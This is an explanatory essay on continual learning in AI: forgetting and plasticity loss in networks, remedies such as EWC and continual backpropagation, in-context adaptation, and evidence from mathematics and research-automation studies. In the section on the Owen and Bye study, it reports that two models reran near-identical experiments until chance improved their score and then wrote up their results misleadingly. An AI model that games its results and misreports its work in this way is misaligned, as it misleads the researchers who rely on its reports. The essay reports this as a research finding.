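In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, the interviewer pointed out, as a possible counterexample, that some of the newest self-driving cars learned mainly in simulation and still work on real roads. Javed replied that engineers must have compared the simulation with the roads and corrected it, probably several times, so people were doing part of the learning. He makes a similar point about computer-generated training data, asking who would produce it if all the labs' engineers went on holiday. This objection would be much weaker if models learned to build and correct their own practice environments. Sutton and Javed also have a stake in the argument, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

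### How far broad preparation might go

Ng agrees that progress is laborious but doesn't expect it to stall. He thinks piecemeal improvements, together with models' limited ability to generalise, will keep driving rapid progress even without a breakthrough. If he is right, models may become able to do most useful work without ever learning as efficiently as people do.

A reader's comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests two ways this could happen. First, just as training on a huge variety of text gave models a broad common-sense understanding of the world, training on enough varied practice environments might produce agents that can enter an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do, taking notes as they go. Second, many copies of a model could learn together. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to master a job, but 10,000 copies do that job and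 pool what they learn, they would gather the necessary experience in a tenth of the time one person would take. The comment adds that the copies could eventually decide for themselves which skills they lack and build environments to practise them, which would answer Javed's question about the engineers' holiday.

Pooling works only if many copies can gain relevant experience at the same time. The commenter concedes that no one could learn to win a war by sending 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. A rule that exists in only one firm poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much work is common to many employers and how much is specific to one. Patel thinks people underrate the second kind, but he gives examples rather than an estimate of its share. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that data shortages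 will slow AI down but won't stop it from quickly automating most economic work afterwards. Millidge doubts that developers could reach that point by having experts cover every human skill one at a time, which would take a very long time and cost an enormous amount.

Whether any of this matters also depends on what people want from AI. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar. In his talk there, Kanan said that researchers had for years treated continual learning as a prerequisite for AGI, but that many people now claimed AGI had arrived, at least under loose definitions based on labour. He proposed two separate aims for the field. One is to keep models useful for automating work, through fast updates that need little computation. The other is to build human-like minds that form memories and reuse them over long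 periods. Andrew Lampinen likewise questions the need for continual learning in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, but he accepts much of the critics' diagnosis. He thinks language models are weakest at building on earlier learning, even though they have trained on a huge number of related tasks.

### New mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that preparation can produce more than rehearsed answers. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wrote in August that an OpenAI system had impressed and frightened mathematicians by producing new results, with proofs that others could check independently. If no one has ever solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data, so contamination can't explain these results. The model may well have read about every method it used, as a human mathematician would have, but it still had to find a combination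 that works.

The results may still come from targeted training, because computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, which lets developers give models an enormous amount of practice. But the practice evidently gave the models an ability that extends beyond the problems they practised on, which weakens any argument that treats preparation and real ability as alternatives. The results don't refute the numbered argument, because a model could excel at new mathematics and still be slow to learn a job in a laboratory or a bank.

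The results also don't show that models learn efficiently. A proof is equally valid whether it took three attempts or three million. Detecting learning would require comparing a model's performance with and without past experience, and a proof doesn't provide that comparison.

Even before the 2026 results, Sutton had offered an explanation for AI's success in mathematics. When Patel mentioned in September 2025 that a model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics mostly involves working out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he added that researchers already know the permitted steps in a proof, just as they know the moves in a board game. He thinks the field still lacks systems that learn for themselves how their surroundings work and use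 that knowledge to plan.

The new proofs are compatible with this view, but they count against another of Sutton's suggestions. He told Patel that models may solve problems without generalising in any interesting sense, because sometimes the only method that works on their training examples also works on all the other problems. That might be true of school arithmetic, but it doesn't explain well a proof that people had failed to find for decades, since the methods that worked on earlier problems had not been enough.

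### Open-ended research

AI systems perform much worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their project, agents based on leading models wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

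This is roughly what the argument from targeted training predicts, because reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check success. But the same evidence could also mean that open-ended work is simply harder for models, or that it requires judgement missing from the training data. A poor first attempt also doesn't show how fast a model would improve with feedback, so these tests measure learning no more directly than ordinary examinations.

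The study by Owen and Bye comes closer, because it gave models a long time to experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to invent a method for the later stages of a model's training that would beat SDPO, a strong existing method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and wrote up their results misleadingly.

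In the follow-up tests, Astra, the newer model that had probably seen the paper, got the highest score but still did not match SDPO. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. The models' difficulty therefore can't be only that they hadn't been prepared with the answer. A lack of automatic checking can't fully explain it either, because this task had a numerical score.

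The study covers a single invention, SDPO, and sets a high bar because SDPO was successful enough to be published. Many human teams with the same computing time would presumably have found nothing as good. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been very fast, and that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The study is good evidence that these models could not replace a strong research team in October 2026, but weak evidence of any permanent limit.

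The state of AI research matters to this dispute because some people think labs need only train an automated researcher, which can then discover how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. The reader who commented on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that models only have to speed up human researchers, and that a large enough speedup might cut a remaining 5 to 15 years of work to 1 to 3. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a pace that would cut ten years of work to five.

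## What happens to a network trained on one task after another?

A network that is simply trained on each new task as it arrives usually loses skills it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After a great many tasks, it usually also becomes worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Experiments on small and medium-sized networks show both problems clearly. Both seem less severe in large pretrained models, but it is unclear whether that would hold over thousands of tasks in a row.

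### Why a second task damages the first

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. Suppose a tiny network scores refund requests, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the item arrived damaged, and its second, x₂, is 1 if the customer paid with a voucher. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.

Task A is to approve refunds for damaged items bought with a card, so the inputs are (1, 0) and the correct score is 1. Training raises w₁ to 1. It leaves w₂ at 0, because a weight whose input is 0 has no effect on the score.

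Task B is to refuse refunds for damaged items bought with a voucher. The inputs are (1, 1) and the correct score is 0, but the network gives 1. Both weights affect this error equally, so each training step lowers them by the same amount. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, the first step takes the weights to 0.9 and −0.1, and training ends near 0.5 and −0.5. The network now gets task B right, but its score for a damaged item bought with a card has dropped from 1 to 0.5, although the correct score for task A is still 1.

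The network was capable of both tasks, since weights of 1 and −1 give the right score on each. Training missed this solution because the loss for task B included no examples from task A, so the fall in w₁ did not increase that loss. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the same explanation for deep networks, where weights that are important for task A change to meet the objectives of task B.

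### Replay, penalties and extra capacity

Researchers have tried many remedies, which *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) sorts into five families. Three common approaches are replaying old examples, penalising changes to important weights, and adding new weights.

Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks with examples of the new one. If the refund network trains on both kinds of request in turn, its weights settle at 1 and −1, because any fall in w₁ now increases the loss on task A. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a theory of human memory that resembles replay. On this theory, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly, and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences.

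Replay works well, but storage and computation grow with the number of tasks. If every old task gets as much practice as the new one, the hundredth task takes 100 times as much training as the first, and the whole series takes about 50 times as much as it would without replay. Developers often go further and train a new network from scratch on all the old and new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, call this the most common way to add substantial new data, and note that it may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

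Penalties avoid the need to keep old examples. Hinton and Plaut experimented in 1987 with a network that had "fast" weights, which changed easily, and "slow" weights, which resisted change. The best-known modern version is Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the network has learned task A, EWC trains it on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)².

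L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B. The sum runs over every weight i in the network. θᵢ is the weight's current value and θᴬᵢ its value at the end of task A, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ estimates how much the weight matters to task A. It comes from the Fisher information, which near the best solution approximates how sharply the loss on task A curves upwards as the weight changes. The researcher chooses λ to set the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

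In the refund network, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, since only w₁ affected task A. EWC therefore changes only w₂, and training ends at the ideal weights of 1 and −1. If both springs had a stiffness of 1 and λ were also 1, training would end at about 0.67 and −0.33. The network would then score 0.67 on task A and 0.33 on task B, both of which are wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found much the same pattern in a real network. They made a series of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, by shuffling every image's pixels in a fixed order that differed for each task. Ordinary training caused severe forgetting. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the old task but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. With EWC, the network learned one task after another with only a modest rise in errors.

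The researchers then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, switching from game to game and sometimes returning to an earlier one. Each game was worth at most 1 point, earned by playing at human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Agents without EWC never learned more than one game at a time and stayed below 1 point in total. Agents with EWC learned several games but did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each. The EWC agents also stored recent experience from each game and had a few weights specific to it, so they combined EWC's penalty with a little replay and extra capacity.

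EWC needs extra memory because it stores three numbers for each weight: its current value, its old value and its importance. A more serious problem is that the estimates of importance can be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise in directions that were completely unimportant according to the Fisher estimate still lowered the agent's score. EWC can also slow new learning. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on altered MNIST images but found that the network learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

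Adding capacity prevents forgetting more directly. A developer can freeze the weights for task A and create new ones for task B, so that training on B cannot affect A. But a network that adds weights for every task keeps growing, and the system must work out which weights to use. If each task's weights are entirely separate, the tasks also learn nothing from one another, like the factory owner's thousand controllers.

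### How plasticity declines

A network could remember every old task and still fail as a lifelong learner if it became unable to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint of the 2024 paper, by turning the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs into a very long series of easy tasks. In each task the network had to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses in the first task and stop signs and school buses in the next. The 1,000 categories allow about half a million pairs, and their average difficulty stays the same over a random series.

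For each task, a network with six layers trained on 1,200 small images and then classified 200 new ones. It went through the training images 250 times in batches of 100, making 3,000 updates per task and 6 million over 2,000 tasks. The researchers reset the two output units before each task, but all the earlier layers kept their weights from the previous task. They tested the network on each task right after training on it, so forgetting could not explain a decline in accuracy.

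The preprint reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so the error rate roughly doubled. By then the deep network did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. The August 2024 version in *Nature* gives the early figure as "up to 88%" and also reports accuracy near or below the linear network's level by task 2,000. The timing of the decline depended on the step size. With the largest of the three main step sizes, accuracy was highest for the first two tasks and then fell below the linear network's. With smaller steps, accuracy first rose and later fell.

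The decline was smaller in a more typical image classifier. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. They kept the old categories in the training data to prevent forgetting, and compared the network at every stage with one trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier training helped the network up to 40 categories. After that, the network did worse than the one trained from scratch, and at 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower.

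The most dramatic failures came from reinforcement learning. A network controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant, which earned reward mainly for moving forwards. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, so the network had to adjust how the ant walked. A standard learning method, PPO, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

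Even with constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing in every attempt. The data the network learned from still changed because the ant's own behaviour changed. Dohare and colleagues blame both problems for the collapse, since the network forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn it. They point out that researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, which would have hidden the failure.

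### What changes inside the network

Only the learner's weights differ between the first task and the 2,000th. They start small and random, and by the end they suit whichever task came last. In a long series of shuffled MNIST tasks, Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline.

Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training doesn't change them. Such a unit is called dead. With one step size, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, the popular training method that PPO normally uses, about 60% were dead.

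The average size of the weights rose steadily. Large weights can make the loss very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A training step small enough to be safe in the steep directions then makes hardly any progress in the flat ones.

The network's features became less varied as units increasingly responded in the same way, so many added nothing. Dohare and colleagues measured this by the effective rank of a layer, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the share of the layer's total activity that belongs to the kth independent pattern. If four patterns have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one pattern has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is only about 1.2, and the network has little variety to use in learning the next task.

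These are correlations, and they don't account for all loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without noticeably worsening any of the three measures. Later papers have looked for deeper causes. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) analyses why gradient descent cannot escape once units have become frozen or duplicated. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates, so ordinary training never separates them. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) finds that the loss surface has already lost most of its useful curvature when a network begins a task it will fail to learn. These accounts may well describe the same problem in different ways, but no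 one has yet shown that a single mechanism causes all of it.

### Reinitialising little-used units

If fresh random weights are what make a new network easy to train, one remedy is to keep supplying them. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021), in *Continual Backprop*, had already proposed a method that does this, and the 2024 paper tested a version called continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the ordinary way but also keeps a running score of how useful each hidden unit is:

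new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.

A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer gives its output little weight. Every so often, the method picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those weights. The zeros also give the unit a score of zero, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is rare. In the 100-category experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per unit per update, or about one unit every 200 updates.

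In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, this small change eliminated the decline in both image problems and largely prevented it for the ant, where the researchers also added a mild penalty on large weights. The ImageNet network kept its ability to learn and also gained something from its earlier tasks. On the 5,000th pair of categories, its final accuracy was only slightly higher than a new network's, but it reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while the new network needed about 125.

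The 2024 paper concludes that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component", but its own results are less clear-cut. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and adds no randomness, allowed the ImageNet network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On the shuffled digits, though, it only slowed the decline, and with the ant it worked only at a strength that prevented the network from finding the best ways to walk. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* offers a theoretical argument that resets are necessary, but only for a single unit facing deliberately difficult targets.

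Continual backpropagation also does nothing to prevent forgetting. It scores units on current data, so a unit that was vital to an old task but is idle now gets a low score. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, think such methods probably make forgetting worse. They suggest judging usefulness on old tasks as well as the current one and combining the method with replay, which would bring back some of replay's demands on memory and computation.

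The same paper tested whether the remedy also works in transformers. The researchers suspected that replacing whole units was too crude, especially in small networks, so they replaced individual weights instead. They multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss would change without it, then gave new random values to the weights with the smallest estimated effect. On shuffled digits, this preserved plasticity even with only ten units per layer, where methods that replace whole units did worse.

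They then trained a vision transformer to classify images, increasing the number of categories from five to 100. By the last stage, its accuracy was almost ten percentage points below that of a transformer trained from scratch. Part of this gap came from layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals in a layer and then multiplies them by a learned number, γ. During the long training, γ shrank drastically, which also shrank the gradients passing back through the layer. Multiplying by 1 + γ instead of γ reduced the gap to about four points. Replacing individual weights narrowed it further but did not close it, and none of the methods helped without the change to γ.

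Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, are more pessimistic about reinitialising parts of a network. In their March experiments, this failed to restore plasticity in vision transformers, while methods that control the size or direction of the updates worked better. The two papers' results differ on how much reinitialisation helps, but in neither did it fully solve the problem for transformers. It is therefore hard to know how far the striking results with simpler networks apply to language models.

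### Do large pretrained models escape these problems?

Lampinen argues that research on continual learning concentrated for too long on small networks trained on many tasks. Developers train a language model in several very different stages. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, often goes through an intermediate stage on more selected material, then learns from examples of good answers, and finally learns from rewards. This process would not work if each stage destroyed the results of the one before or left the model unable to learn in the next.

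Lampinen cites studies that found wider networks forget less on series of visual tasks, partly because the weight changes for different tasks overlap less. In the refund network, both tasks used the input for a damaged item, so changing w₁ for task B also changed the answer to task A. If task B had concerned only vouchers, with inputs (0, 1), training on it would not have changed w₁. A network with many more units has more chances to use different weights for different tasks. Lampinen also reports that pretrained image and language models forget less than models trained from scratch, and that the benefit of pretraining increases with model size.

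Dohare and colleagues found something similar for plasticity. In their shuffled-digit experiments, the decline was worst in small networks, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity within 150 tasks. They say they could not study large language models systematically because a single training run would cost millions of dollars. They also expected plasticity loss to matter little over a few tasks, and their image classifier benefited from its earlier training until it had learned 40 categories. Both sides would therefore predict that a training process with a handful of stages would succeed. That success is weaker evidence about a model that updates its weights after every working day for years.

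Language models also show signs of this problem. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that extending a language model's pretraining can make later fine-tuning less successful. They compare this with older experiments in which networks first trained on part of a dataset ended up performing worse than networks trained on all of it at once.

Lampinen adds that layer normalisation and weight decay, both common in language models, can substantially reduce the loss of plasticity. The evidence for weight decay is fairly good, although too much decay hinders learning. The evidence for normalisation is mixed. With an online form of normalisation, Dohare and colleagues' network performed better on the shuffled digits at first but then declined more sharply. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Lyle and colleagues, layer normalisation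 prevented plasticity loss only when combined with an extra step that controls the size of the weights.

Sudden switches between unrelated tasks don't seem to fully explain loss of plasticity. Lampinen says some researchers think the loss is an artefact of such switches, and that a network might cope if its environment changed gradually. Shuffling all the pixels in an image is certainly an unnatural kind of change. But Dohare and colleagues also saw errors rise when only one input bit flipped at a time, at long intervals, and the ant's performance collapsed on a floor that never changed. The network in the one-bit problem had just five hidden units, so we can't tell from it what would happen in a large model.

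### Recovering what a network seems to have forgotten

Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. According to Lampinen, several studies found that the damage is worst in the output layers, while earlier layers often preserve information about old tasks. Retraining only the output layers can then restore much of the old performance.

For example, after task B, the refund network had weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and scored 0.5 on task A instead of 1. If the developer multiplies the final score by 2, task A gives 1 again and task B still gives 0. The network still distinguished the two kinds of request, and only the scale of its score was wrong.

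That is encouraging for developers, because a small repair takes much less work than learning the task again. But someone has to notice the loss and have some examples of the old task to repair it. An assistant that gets Friday's refund wrong is of little use to the customer, even if an engineer could recover the right answer from its middle layers. Lampinen accepts that these findings do not completely resolve the problem of forgetting, and argues only that it may not be fundamental.

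### The missing benefit to later learning

A network could keep all its old skills and stay as easy to train as a new one, but still not use what it learns on one task to improve at others, as people do. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts usually learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Researchers call the benefit to later tasks forward transfer. EWC mainly protects what a network already knows, and continual backpropagation mainly keeps it able to learn, so both could do their jobs while the network took as long to learn task 2,001 as it did to learn task 1.

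The usual experiments reveal little about forward transfer. Consecutive shuffled-digit tasks have almost nothing in common, so learning one can do little to help with the next. The drop from 125 passes to 10 on ImageNet shows that forward transfer can happen, but all of those tasks required telling two kinds of photograph apart. Dohare and colleagues describe overcoming the loss of plasticity as only the first step towards fast learning on future data.

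Lampinen also thinks language models are weakest at forward transfer. Greater size and more pretraining seem to reduce interference, but that doesn't by itself explain how learning one task would make the next one easier.

He sees two possibilities. Developers may already have the necessary parts, such as written notes, search and occasional training on the notes, and the main obstacle may be the expense and difficulty of combining them. Or the problem may be the sharp division between what a model learns within its context window and what it learns in its weights. Brains also have several learning systems, but their timescales overlap. Connections between neurons can change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime.

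## Does a model with fixed weights learn when it adapts to its context?

A model with fixed weights can learn, if learning means that feedback improves its later answers. This is harder to call lifelong learning, because what a model learns from its context usually disappears when the conversation ends. Researchers also disagree about whether the context is part of the learner or only something the learner reads.

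### How a fixed network can improve

A network with fixed weights can give a better answer to the same question if its input includes a record of earlier attempts and corrections. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer as a random draw from p(· | z, x). The current question is x, and z is everything the system carries over from earlier, which may include past messages, saved notes and the weights. If z stays the same, so does the probability of each answer to a given question. In a conversation, z grows with every message, although the weights don't change.

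Suppose a shop has invented its own shelf codes, and an employee asks a model for them one item at a time. Each code is the last letter of the item's name followed by the number of vowels in the name, but the employee never states this rule.

The model guesses L4 for "lamp", and the employee corrects it to P1. The P is probably the last letter, but the 1 could be the number of vowels, the item's place in the conversation, the number of letters minus three, or a 1 that appears in every code. The model guesses L1 for "stool", and the employee corrects it to L2, which rules out a constant 1. The model then guesses F3 for "shelf", and the employee corrects it to F1. The item's place would have given 3, and the number of letters minus three would have given 2, so only the number of vowels still fits. If the model considered only these four possibilities and started with them equally likely, the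 probability of the right one would be 1/4 after the first correction, 1/3 after the second and 1 after the third.

The model's output for "bookcase" is now E4, which is correct. Neither E nor 4 appeared in any correction, so the model has gone beyond recall, with no change to its weights. Real models may not work through a list of possibilities like this, but the example shows that a fixed procedure can give better answers as its available history grows.

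*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning from examples is only one part of a much wider range of adaptation. This range runs from basic language abilities to the flexible use of new information, and includes following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of measurements. Some of this is learning only in a very weak sense. Few people would say a reader learns something by using one sentence to work out who "she" is in the next. The shelf codes are a stronger case, because the model gets a general rule from feedback and applies it to a new item.

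### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Language models acquire this ability as a by-product of predicting text. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained for it directly in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They built the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, a network that acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA sees the world from a first-person view and earns reward only while it meets the task's goal. Each task can have its own rules about what happens when objects meet. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some of the rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment.

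AdA attempted each task several times in a row. Each attempt lasted between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then returned to its starting state, but AdA kept its memory of what had happened. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to increase the reward. AdA could earn more in later attempts if it used the early ones to discover the hidden rules, so training favored weights that led it to do so. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training changes the weights slowly, and the resulting network then adapts much faster by changing only its memory.

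In the slow process, the single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and early in training AdA learned to imitate a smaller network that the researchers had already trained. According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduced an environment that needs less compute for similar research, a single training run of AdA took five weeks.

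The researchers then fixed the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 tasks outside its training set. On over 80% of them, its score improved with more attempts. They also compared it with human players on 30 tasks they had designed by hand. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few attempts. The comparison is rough because the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

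AdA's behaviour also looked like learning. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts, and once it found the right one, it collected the objects more efficiently. With eight attempts, it did almost as well as a version the researchers had fine-tuned on the test tasks.

However, AdA's training limited what it could learn later. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations were extremely rare in its training world. AdA also stopped improving after 13 attempts when it had trained on no more than six. Training it on up to 24 attempts and giving it a longer memory allowed it to keep adapting for more than 30 minutes. So the fixed weights held a fairly general learning procedure, but it did not work equally well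 on every task or for any length of time.

AdA was not a lifelong learner either. It lost its memory at the start of each new task, so it carried nothing it had learned from one test task to the next. Chollet made the same simplification when he reset a system between tasks.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026) describes a more recent agent that gets further within a single run. Its network has fixed weights and keeps its latest experience in detail and the rest in a fixed-size summary. On the paper's benchmarks, the agent kept adapting for far longer than the periods it had trained on. Keeping everything is not always best, according to the paper, because when a hidden task changes, evidence about the old task can interfere with adapting to the new one.

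### When has an agent stopped learning?

AdA changes its behaviour without changing its weights. Whether this counts as learning depends on which of the two we use to define learning. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) leave the answer open in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They call a problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". Like Legg and Hutter, they treat an agent as a rule for choosing actions based on its history.

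The definition of stopping starts with a set of base behaviours, called a basis. At each point in its history, an agent acts as one of these behaviours would, and it learns by switching between them. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) puts it more simply, an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one base behaviour permanently. An agent that never does so is a continual learner relative to that basis.

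In the shop example, the base behaviours could be the four possible rules for the number in a shelf code. The model switches between them as corrections arrive, and it stops learning once it settles on counting vowels. If the shop instead kept changing its rule forever, at random times and without notice, a model that had settled on one rule would go wrong after the next change. The best models would have to keep switching, so the problem would be continual.

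Abel and colleagues tested a case like this in a small grid world with ten versions, each with its own layout and rewards. At every step, the world had a 0.1% chance of switching to another version. They compared two learners that differed only in their step size, the amount by which each new experience changed their estimates. The learner with a constant step size earned more reward on average than the one whose step size shrank to zero, because the shrinking step size gradually stopped that learner from responding to change.

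Whether a language model with fixed weights counts as learning depends on the choice of basis. Suppose each base behaviour is a fixed way of answering the current message that ignores all earlier ones. A model that changes its answers in response to corrections is then switching between base behaviours, and it is a continual learner if it never stops switching. Now suppose each base behaviour is the whole network with one setting of its weights, reading the full history. A model with fixed weights is then a single base behaviour, so it never switches and does not learn. The model gives the same answers in both cases, but the first basis counts the context as part of the agent's changing state and the second counts it as input to an unchanging agent.

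This problem extends beyond language models. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, any problem that is continual relative to one basis is not continual relative to some other. They don't think this makes their definition empty. They conjecture that every definition of learning needs an arbitrary reference point, and add that limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice in practice. Their main example of a natural basis is the set of possible weights for a network. This suits someone designing a training method, but it can't settle whether in-context learning counts as learning, because it excludes the context from the start.

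The definition also requires change but not improvement. An agent that alternates forever between pressing left and pressing right, regardless of reward, is a continual learner relative to the base behaviours "always left" and "always right". Success matters only when the definition is applied to problems instead of agents, because it then depends on what the best agents would do.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, but ask for much more. They want an agent to learn throughout one uninterrupted life, with no resets and no signal that the task has changed. Yet in October they conceded that lifelong competence need not require a network's parameters "to change forever". An agent could learn a general enough way of adapting in finite time and then apply it with fixed weights.

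Their concession applies only if new evidence can still change some persistent internal state and, through it, the agent's later behaviour. AdA satisfies this condition within a task but not from one task to the next. A language model with only a context window satisfies it until the evidence leaves the window. This seems a better test than whether the weights change, because it concerns what experience does for the agent rather than where the agent stores it. It is a proposed definition of the goal, though, and Meinert and colleagues know of no published agent with all ten of the properties they want.

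### Three levels of lifelong learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning according to what changes, rather than giving a single yes-or-no answer. They call a system frozen only if it has none of the three. A comment under Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions their taxonomy.

| Type of system | What changes | How long the change lasts | What happens to the shelf codes |
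|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable | Every request gets a fresh guess |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | The model uses the three corrections later in the same conversation |
| Storage-based | A store outside the model, such as a file of notes | Across sessions | The system saves the rule and looks it up next week |
| Parameter-based | The system's parameters, usually weights | Across sessions | Further training builds the rule into the network |

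A system can combine these levels. On this account, a model with fixed weights is not necessarily frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues also don't count every change in weights as continual learning. They exclude new versions released by a developer and one-off fine-tuning started by a user, because the system isn't adapting continuously and automatically to its own experience in either case.

They have a practical reason for putting all three under one name. Developers usually test a model just before its release and assume that the results will still hold afterwards. But a long conversation can already weaken a model's safeguards or make its answers less accurate without changing the weights, and anyone who tests only the released model could miss this. The argument is useful to evaluators, who need to know about every kind of change, but it gives less support for calling in-context adaptation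 "learning", since some of the changes are for the worse.

### What the context loses

The strongest objections concern how much a context can hold and how long it lasts. Hou and colleagues argue that the context window, external memory and weights suit different timescales and amounts of information, so one cannot replace another. They expect that replacing continual learning with ever longer contexts will create a bottleneck on long tasks. For instance, if an assistant's work produced 50,000 tokens a day, it would fill a one-million-token window in 20 days.

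Longer windows also require more memory and computation. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard transformer keeps a detailed record of every token in its window, and that the computation needed to relate the tokens to one another grows with the square of the length. Doubling the text therefore roughly quadruples this computation. Models also don't use everything in the window equally well. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) cites two known failures: models may overlook information in the middle of a long input, and their performance may decline as the input grows, which researchers call context rot.

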